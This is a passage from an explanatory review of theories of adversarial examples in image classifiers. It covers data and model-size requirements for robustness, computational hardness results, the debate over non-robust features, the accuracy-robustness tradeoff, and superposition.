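The numerator of this fraction settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. The researchers ran 10,000 simulations with standard random starting weights, of which 2,368 reached a small loss. They calculated that in about 10% of those 2,368 runs, the constant is at least 1. In such a run, the denominator must reach about 100 before the boundary is within 0.01 of its best position, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

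The finding concerns the final approach to the optimum, and it doesn't show that these small networks are fragile. If the constant is 1, the boundary is already 0.9 from the nearer training point when the denominator reaches 10. For one range of starting weights with zero biases, the researchers also proved a lower bound on the boundary's distance from its best position at every step after an early stage. This bound is only about 0.024 at the start of that period, and it shrinks later. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow dynamics can arise in part of a larger network. That is plausible, but their proof covers only the two-unit case.

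## Does robustness need more data, larger models or more computation?

People recognise photographs despite small changes, so a robust classifier of photographs almost certainly exists. Several theories start from that point and argue that a robust classifier costs more to learn than an accurate one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known method produced fragile classifiers:

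- no robust classifier exists
- finding one takes too much training data
- the data are sufficient, but finding one takes too much computation
- nobody has found the right algorithm yet

Later work added another possible cost, the size of the model.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can need far more data than accuracy. Their main model has two classes of inputs in d dimensions, one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The length of θ is √d, and σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The learner knows all this except the direction of θ.

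One example is enough to learn an accurate classifier. If x is an example of the first class, the learner uses x as the weights of a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of a new input by the corresponding weight, adds the products, and labels the input by the sign of the sum.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. A single coordinate is weak evidence of the class, because its average differs by only 2 between the classes and its noise has a standard deviation of 5. But the score combines the evidence from all 10,000 coordinates. For a new input from the first class, it averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it falls below zero only about 4 times in 100,000.

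The same classifier has almost no resistance to attack. By Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, an attacker who can shift each coordinate by ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are a noisy copy of θ, and their average absolute value is 4.07, mostly because of the noise. With ε = 0.5, a tenth of the natural noise in a coordinate, the attacker lowers the average score by about 20,300, from 10,000 to −10,300. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the absolute weights would add up to only 10,000. The same attack would then leave an average score of 5,000, ten standard deviations above zero.

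More examples help because the learner can average them, which reduces the noise in each weight to σ/√n for n examples.

| Training examples | Error rate on clean inputs | Error rate under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | more than 99.99% |
| 3 | less than 1 in a billion | 92% |
| 5 | less than 1 in a billion | 43% |
| 10 | less than 1 in a billion | 0.4% |

The attack stops working once the noise in the weights, multiplied by ε, is small compared with the true weights of 1. That requires n to be of order ε²σ². Since σ² is of order √d in this model, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√d. With σ raised in proportion to d^(1/4), the attack succeeds half the time at about 5 examples in 10,000 dimensions and at about 48 in a million, where one example is still enough for accuracy.

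These figures are for averaging, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. Suppose each coordinate of θ is drawn from a standard bell curve. After n examples, the best prediction is that new inputs of the first class will be centred on some point z, and those of the second class on −z. If every coordinate of z is within ε of zero, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Both classes are then centred on zero and the training data doesn't help to tell them apart, so any classifier is wrong half of the time on average. This happens whenever n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d.

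The proof also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. The change z depends on the training data and not on the learning method, so the same change works against every classifier trained on that data.

The guarantee is weak in ordinary dimensions, though. With the noise levels used above and ε = 0.5, it doesn't rule out any number of examples in 10,000 dimensions. In a million dimensions, it shows only that one or two examples are too few, while averaging needs dozens. The theorem establishes how the gap grows with dimension, but the true gap in a given dimension could be anywhere between the theorem's lower bound and what averaging needs.

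### Does the gap appear in real data?

The size of the gap depends on the distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the class label slightly more than half the time. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough to make it both accurate and robust.

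Most pixels in MNIST digits are almost black or almost white. Adding a fixed rounding layer to an MNIST network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed for robustness. With ε = 0.1, ordinary training plus this layer came close to the best robust accuracy of the time. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where intermediate colour values matter.

In real training runs on CIFAR-10, a shortage of data seemed to limit robustness. An adversarially trained network learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but its accuracy on test images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on clean images. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

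Bubeck and colleagues proved an upper limit on the gap using a learner with unlimited computing time. Suppose one of N candidate classifiers is robust for the task. The learner tests every candidate under attack on the training data and keeps the best. Each extra example makes it less likely that a bad candidate looks good by luck, so the number of examples needed grows only as log N. Schmidt and colleagues' first model has essentially 2^d possible centres, so the limit for that model is proportional to d.

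They took this as evidence against a shortage of data in general. I find it less reassuring for photographs. If a neural network with m weights generates the images of each class, their bound on the number of examples needed is proportional to m times the number of layers and a logarithmic factor. A generator of realistic photographs can have many millions of weights, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the bound doesn't rule out a severe shortage on the data sets that researchers use.

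Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into two parts. One measures whether the classifier gives the right answer on the clean input, and the other whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Only the first part needs labels. They proved that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in Schmidt and colleagues' model needs almost as few labels as ordinary learning. A training method based on this idea improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This supports the view that robustness needs more data, since the extra images helped even without labels.

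More training data does not always narrow the gap between robust and ordinary models in accuracy on clean, or unaltered, inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied two models like those of Schmidt and colleagues. They proved that the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers can grow as the training set grows, and worked out when it starts to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that extra data can even lower a robust model's clean accuracy. Both results concern clean test inputs, so they do not contradict the need for more data to resist attacks.

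### A smooth fit needs many parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how large a model must be to be robust. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, L, the steepest slope of the model's output anywhere. If the output at an input is +1, an attacker has to move the input by at least 1/L to bring the output to zero, so a small L guarantees robustness.

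Their theorem covers models with p parameters trained on n examples in d dimensions, with inputs scaled to a length of about 1. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them more closely than the noise would allow a perfect predictor to. Then, with high probability and apart from constants and logarithms,

L is at least about √(nd/p)

Fitting n training examples means solving n equations, which normally takes about n unknowns. A model with about n parameters can therefore fit the data, but its slope is then at least about √d, where d is the number of values in each input. Keeping the slope from growing with d takes about nd parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so √d is about 55 and nd is about 154 million.

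The argument is short if the labels are coin tosses and the model must fit them exactly.

1. Fix one function with slope at most L before seeing any data. Isoperimetry, the property behind the sphere theorem, keeps its output within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs. The function cannot be +1 on a fair share of inputs and −1 on another, so one of these two sets has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
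2. Fitting n examples requires about n/2 hits on that rare set. The probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the law.

No theorem of this form could require many more parameters. Random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are more than 1 apart, so a model can put a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training point, with a height equal to that point's label. The model's slope stays below a constant, and its n(d + 1) parameters are the coordinates and labels of the n training points.

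### How far does the law reach?

The law also holds for inputs that don't exactly follow a bell curve, including mixtures of distributions with isoperimetry and some curved surfaces, where the surface's own dimension replaces d. But *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the guarantee depends on how outputs concentrate around their average. If they have exponential tails, which are heavier than those of a bell curve, the same law holds as long as the model's complexity (roughly p times a logarithm) is at most 61n. For larger models, the guaranteed slope falls to about n√d/p. By this bound, keeping the slope constant would take only about n√d parameters, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. The paper also proves that some distributions allow the smaller slope, though the proof applies only when the complexity is more than about 270 million times n.

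The factor d disappears without a concentration assumption. Peter credits *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) with a law of order √(n/p) for any bounded data. So the claim that robustness multiplies the necessary model size by the dimension depends on the data being concentrated. CIFAR-10 images showed little concentration in the half-space tests, at least for ℓ∞ changes, so d for photographs can't just be the number of pixel values.

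Bubeck and Sellke used an estimated effective dimension instead, and called the resulting predictions highly speculative. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, they assumed a dimension between 15 and 150, and so predicted that a robust network needs between one million and ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained MNIST networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, with 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke predicted at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing networks trained for robustness had between 100 million and one billion. They suggested that the small size of these networks might explain why robust ImageNet models didn't exist yet.

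The ImageNet prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension, which the paper sets about two orders of magnitude below the 200,000 pixel values. The paper also cites a published estimate of only about 40. Multiplying 40 by 14 million images gives 560 million parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. However, the paper notes that a manifold of small physical size behaves as if its dimension were larger, so 40 may be too low. The comparison also ignores constants, and the law describes how the required number of parameters grows, not the exact number a model needs. With the explicit constant in Peter's version of the theorem, the lower bound on the slope is at most 0.11, even for a CIFAR-10 model with one parameter per image. Any function that gives +1 and −1 at two points less than 2 apart already has a slope above 1, so the theorem adds nothing at this size.

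Two of its other assumptions matter more for explaining adversarial examples. First, the labels must be noisy and the model must fit the noise. Without noise, a small family of models could contain a smooth, perfect classifier. For example, a classifier for the concentric spheres needs only one number, a threshold on the input's length. The law's conclusion also doesn't apply if training stops before the model starts to fit the noise. Photographs in standard collections mostly have clear labels, so Bubeck and Sellke had to interpret "noise" loosely, as the hard part of the task.

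Second, L is the steepest slope *anywhere*, so a large L doesn't prove that most inputs have adversarial examples. A model could be steep in a few tiny regions and nearly flat around typical inputs, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It proves that, if p is at least n, a classifier that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). When p ≈ n, this bound is 1/√d, or about 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image. Keeping the distance constant as d grows again takes about nd parameters. The paper's first version covers only finite families of classifiers, and the extension to ordinary networks uses a different measure, based on how decisively the network's scores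 favour one class.

The law also requires a limit on the size of the weights, because a single number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of data. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that breaks the law in this way. For two layers, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured that no limit is necessary, and that a network with m hidden units has a slope of at least about √(n/m). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved this up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. Each ReLU unit bends the output along a flat surface, and bends along different surfaces cannot cancel each other. If the network's slope never exceeds L, no bend can change the slope by more than 2L. Any function with a small slope that a network produces with very large weights can therefore also be produced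 with moderate ones. The argument doesn't cover smooth activations, which have no such bends.

### Do larger models become robust by themselves?

The law implies that a small model cannot be smooth, but leaves open whether training makes a large one smooth. The available results are mixed. Peter's review describes work by Bombari and colleagues on two simplified kinds of network. One, in which training changes only the last layer, stays fragile at every size. The other, with a suitable activation, becomes robust once p reaches about nd. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments on two-layer networks, extra width made almost no difference to robustness.

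Von Berg and colleagues found that on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance to the decision boundary grew with the width of the network, in step with test accuracy. But a somewhat larger average distance is not nearly enough to make a network robust. Nie and colleagues' attack usually succeeded even against commercial multimodal models, which are far larger, and this suggests that size alone is not sufficient. Size may still be necessary, and Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which larger networks gained more in robustness than in clean accuracy.

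### A robust rule that no efficient algorithm can find

Robust learning can also require more computation. Bubeck and colleagues built a task with d-dimensional inputs in which a robust classifier exists and about d examples contain enough information to find it, but a large class of algorithms would need exponentially many steps. The inputs look like bell-curve noise except in a few hidden directions. Along those directions, the two classes cluster around different, well-separated values, which Bubeck and colleagues chose so that the averages, variances and many higher moments match those of a bell curve.

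The proof covers algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries. Such an algorithm picks a function of the input and label and receives that function's average over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent works this way, as do most standard learning methods. Unless a query matches the hidden directions, its answer is almost the same as it would be for pure noise. There are exponentially many possible sets of directions, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them.

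The task so far is hard to learn even without robustness. To make it easy to learn without robustness, the researchers added one coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can achieve perfect accuracy using that coordinate alone. But an attacker who can change the input by ρ can make the coordinate useless, and the classifier then has to solve the original hard task.

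Statistical queries are a restricted kind of computation, so *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, later in 2018) replaced the hidden directions with cryptography. One class consists of truly random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The generator repeatedly takes square roots modulo a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and outputs whether each result is odd or even. Anyone who knows the primes can recognise its strings, but telling them from random strings without the primes would break the quadratic residuosity assumption, a standard assumption in cryptography that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo N.

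A robust classifier exists because the generator's strings are rare. Suppose it expands 100 bits into 200. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, and fewer than 1 in 600 random strings lie within 20 bit changes of any of them. A classifier can therefore withstand 10 changes on almost every input if it labels everything within 10 changes of a generated string "generated" and everything else "random". A learner with unlimited time could find the primes by trying every possibility, using a number of examples proportional to their length in bits, but no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. An extra coordinate again reveals the label on clean inputs.

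Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found a weakness in this construction. Someone who knows the primes can test whether an unaltered string came from the generator, but an altered string no longer passes the test. The robust classifier therefore has to undo the attack by trying every possible set of changed bits. For 200 bits, this takes about 1.3 million tests if up to three bits were changed, and more than 10¹⁶ if up to ten were. The original classifier is therefore efficient only against a small, fixed number of changes. They repaired the construction with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a classifier can restore changed bits directly. The new version tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. It also needs only the weakest common assumption in cryptography, that there are one-way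 functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

They also constructed tasks in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient classifier is robust, so even knowing the rule would not help. Computational limits can also hinder attackers. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes tasks in which adversarial examples exist but attackers with limited computing power rarely find them. Ordinary image networks lack this protection, since one gradient step often finds an error.

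Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn said the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions, such as photographs. Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that it is. They proved that any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is hard to learn, in their sense, can be turned into a one-way function, a basic building block of cryptography. They would be surprised if classifying natural images produced cryptography, so they suspect that efficient learning methods exist but haven't been found. Their definition of "hard" is demanding, because it requires one efficient attacker who defeats every efficient learner. Robust learning of photographs could be hard in a weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

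Results on CIFAR-10 are further evidence against the strong form of the thesis. In the constructed tasks, efficient learning gives robust accuracy close to guessing, which would be 10% with ten classes, but the best CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench exceed 70%. Efficient training has already found much of a robust rule for these images. Any computational barrier would therefore have to lie above that level, and these proofs don't establish where.

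## Do adversarial perturbations contain real patterns from the data?

In the computational proofs, one extra coordinate reveals the label on clean inputs, and an attacker can erase it with a tiny change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary photographs contain many signals like this. Networks learn these signals, which people can't see, because they help classify new photographs. An adversarial perturbation reverses them. It looks like noise to a person, but it contains patterns that are associated with the wrong class in real data.

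### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

- a useful feature, for which the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label
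- a robust feature, for which this average stays above zero even when an attacker changes every input to make it as low as possible
- a useful, non-robust feature, which predicts the label on natural inputs but has a negative average under attack

Suppose each input consists of two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Both identify the class equally well, with a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can shift a measurement by 0.2, the usefulness of the first falls only to 0.57, but the usefulness of the second falls to −0.71.

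Nothing in ordinary training favours the first measurement. The most accurate linear classifier is right 92% of the time, and it gives the second measurement ten times the weight of the first because the second varies less. A classifier that uses only the first measurement is right 84% of the time. An attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.2 lowers the accuracy of the classifier that uses both measurements to about 50%, and that of the classifier that uses only the first to 79%.

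### Training on robust features alone

If non-robust features cause fragility, a network trained on data without them should be more robust. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to select which ones to keep. Such a network should rely mostly on robust features, and its next-to-last layer represents those it uses as a list of numbers.

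Each training image, say a frog, was paired with another image picked at random, say a truck. Gradient descent changed the truck's pixels until the robust network's internal activations for it nearly matched those for the frog, and the result was labelled "frog". The new image has the frog features that the robust network uses. Its other features come from a random image, so on average they don't predict the label.

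They then trained a new network normally on these images and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. As a control, they built a second data set using an ordinary network to select the features.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
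| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the network that selected the features, so the images don't just encode the first network's weights. The experiment is good evidence that fragility depends on the data as well as on the network and the training method.

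The robustness is limited, though. An ℓ2 change of 0.25 is only a seventh of the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that networks given ordinary training on robust features had little robustness to AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Removing non-robust features from the data helps, but it doesn't replace adversarial training.

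### Learning from images that look wrongly labelled

The other experiment tests whether the perturbations themselves contain useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image. They used PGD to find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labelled the perturbed image with the wrong class, so a picture of a bird might be labelled "cat" although it still looked like a bird.

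They trained a new network from scratch on only these images, then tested it on unaltered images with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, learning from them would not help the new network classify unaltered images.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
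| Perturbed images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, each class always moved to the next one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine broad groups of animals, so guessing would give about 11%, compared with 10% for CIFAR-10.

The fixed relabelling is the harder test, because the visible content of the images is misleading. Every bird is labelled "cat", so a network that learned from visible shapes would call a normal bird a cat and get almost every test image wrong. The network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%.

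The researchers also repeated the procedure attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so they should contain few useful patterns. The new network gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. The main result is therefore hard to explain as a general benefit of training on noisy images.

The result also counts against Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes adversarial examples, because chance patterns in the training set wouldn't help a second network classify new photographs.

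### Why adversarial examples transfer

If non-robust features belong to the data, networks trained on separate samples of the same data should learn many of the same features. A perturbation that reverses those shared features will then fool all of these networks. Under this account, transfer can still be incomplete, because some architectures may learn a given feature more readily than others.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They attacked a ResNet-50, a common image network, and trained each architecture on the resulting images with the fixed relabelling. Architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The pattern held when they counted only cases in which the second network gave the wrong answer the attacker intended. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, but the prediction was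 specific and could easily have failed.

Non-robust features may also explain why robust learning needs more data, which Schmidt and colleagues had proved for their model. A network that must ignore these features gets less information from each image.

### The debate in Distill

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiments. The disagreements were therefore about what the results meant.

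*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) questioned the random relabelling. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, it no longer predicts the label. But an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it slightly, so it weakly predicts the new label. A network might learn from these small changes in ordinary, visible features.

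To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features that provably withstand ℓ2 changes of 0.25. With the random relabelling, it reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10, well above guessing. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) A nonlinear classifier might extract more. With the fixed relabelling, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust feature of a cat labelled "dog" is still near +1 and so predicts the wrong class. Leakage therefore weakens the 63.3% result from random relabelling but not the 43.7% result from fixed relabelling.

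Training on wrong labels can also succeed without any attack. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and it still classified normal test images well above chance. The labels were another model's errors, which contain information about what that model had learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* with the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second model trained on that label learns to associate green with frogs, which is often right. They regard this as the same process as in their own experiment. But a green background is easy to see, so learning from wrong labels does not by itself prove that the useful patterns are non-robust. The evidence for that is that the perturbations are small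 and that, in the fixed relabelling, the visible content is misleading.

#### Perturbations with no useful pattern

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network and contain nothing that helps another to learn. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the loss for the wrong class on the network under attack. Nakkiran's attack also lowers the loss for the correct class on ten other networks trained for the same task:

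loss of the target network for the wrong class + average loss of the ten others for the correct class

The attack therefore avoids any change that would move the ten other networks towards the wrong class. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on newly trained networks and repeated the fixed relabelling experiment using these perturbations.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Correct labels after training on the images | Shifted labels after training on the images |
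|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 ε = 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 ε = 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the accidental flaws in networks will not eliminate them all. They also pointed out that the perturbations that no longer transferred between networks were the ones networks could no longer learn from, as their account of transfer predicts.

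That reply is fair, but Nakkiran's figures limit the explanation. At the standard attack size, almost every image has a nearby error that other networks don't share. Useful non-robust features can therefore explain the transfer of ordinary attacks better than they can explain why almost every image has errors close to it. Also, after ordinary PGD attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one. So the preference for non-robust features in the original experiment depends on the kind and size of attack.

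Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no useful non-robust features in any intuitive sense. The images are entirely black or entirely white, coded as −1 and +1, with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A deep network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, and pixel changes of only 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility here came from fitting wrong labels, and Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also assumes that the model fits wrong labels.

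#### What counts as a feature, and as robustness

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that combining a robust, useful feature with a useless one that is easy to change gives a feature that is useful and non-robust under the definition. For example, 0.8 times a feature with a usefulness of 0.8, plus 0.6 times pure noise from a direction in which the data hardly vary, has a usefulness of 0.64. An attacker can reverse this mixture by changing only the noise, which carries no information about the class.

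Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point but argued that their experiment excludes such mixtures. An attack would reverse only the useless part of a mixture, leaving the useful part paired with the wrong label, so a new network would not learn to classify normal images. Goh agreed that the experiment separates the two cases, and left finding a definition that also separates them as an open problem.

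Goh's other candidate is a combination of many weak features. In a linear analysis of CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, none of the main directions of variation was both clearly useful and non-robust. Adding up many weak, non-robust directions produced a feature that was both useful and non-robust.

Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who also commented, objected that small pixel changes are only one case of a wider problem. Networks use many kinds of superficial patterns, and fail when those patterns change for any reason, including weather or blur. Adversarial training can replace one set of such patterns with another. In one test, it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should mean more than resistance to small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes. They argued that the existence of other useful patterns that people don't notice supports their thesis.

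*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* later questioned whether non-robust features should be called "useful". It tested them with methods that train without class labels, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match different views of the same image; masked image modelling, which teaches it to fill in hidden parts; and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Robust features and natural images stayed useful across these methods, but non-robust features did poorly. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of learning.

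This counts against treating non-robust features as a property of the data alone, because their usefulness also depends on the learning method. If each method has its own shortcuts, adversarial examples should transfer less well between methods than within one. The relabelling result still holds, since ordinary image classifiers learn from class labels and the patterns help them classify new photographs.

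### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

If non-robust features improve accuracy, a classifier that stops using them should become less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a model of the data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of the d weak features is the label multiplied by a small number η, plus noise of standard deviation 1.

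With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class. The sum of all 10,000 averages 300 for one class and −300 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A model trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average from 300 to −300, which makes the sign of the sum wrong 99.87% of the time. That shift is far too small to change the sign of the reliable feature.

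No other classifier can avoid the problem. After the attack, the weak features look exactly as they normally do in the opposite class. When they disagree with the reliable feature, a classifier has to choose between them:

- On clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time, and following it in those cases causes errors.
- Under attack, the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, and following it is the only way to be correct.

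Each percentage point of clean error that the classifier accepts by following the reliable feature can therefore gain it at most 19 points of robust accuracy. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error rate

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy when p = 95% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.87% | about 2.5% |

More training data doesn't help, because the limit holds even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly.

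Non-robust features do not always force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds one that is fragile because it also relies on a non-robust feature it does not need. Whether photographs resemble this example or Tsipras and colleagues' model is an empirical question.

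Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart image classes are to test whether accuracy and robustness must conflict. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. They proved that if two classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible member, and a change smaller than r can't bring the input closer to the other class than to its own. They concluded that the conflict seen in practice comes from training methods, not from the images themselves.

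The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Samples in high dimensions are usually far apart even when their distributions overlap. In the example with 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 random inputs would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, yet a change of 0.06 is enough to create the conflict. Separation between sampled photographs therefore can't rule out Tsipras and colleagues' model. People classify photographs accurately and ignore changes of this size, which is a better reason to doubt that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs.

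### Features that share space inside a network

A newer explanation attributes a network's vulnerability to how it stores features, rather than to its learning non-robust ones. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 100 outputs can have only 100 perpendicular directions, but it can store more features if their directions are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from any given image, so few of them interfere at once.

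If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features

Interference is the sum of the other features' contributions to the reading of feature j. Suppose that a layer with 100 outputs stores 1,000 features and that each pair of feature directions has an overlap of 0.1 in size. An attacker changes each of the other 999 features by 0.01, choosing the signs so that every contribution raises the reading of feature j. The reading rises by 999 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1, as if feature j were fully present, although the total ℓ2 length of the change is only 0.32. With random signs, the reading would typically change by about 0.03. This is Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument applied to features instead of pixels. The weights that the attacker exploits are the overlaps, which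 arise because the layer stores more features than it has outputs.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition increased, vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis extended the test with networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers. They controlled superposition by changing how rare the features were in the training data, because a network learns to store more features when they are rarer. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dropped when the network stored features in opposite pairs, so that each feature overlapped with only one other. In the reverse test, adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension, and ordinary networks had about twice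 as much interference as adversarially trained ones.

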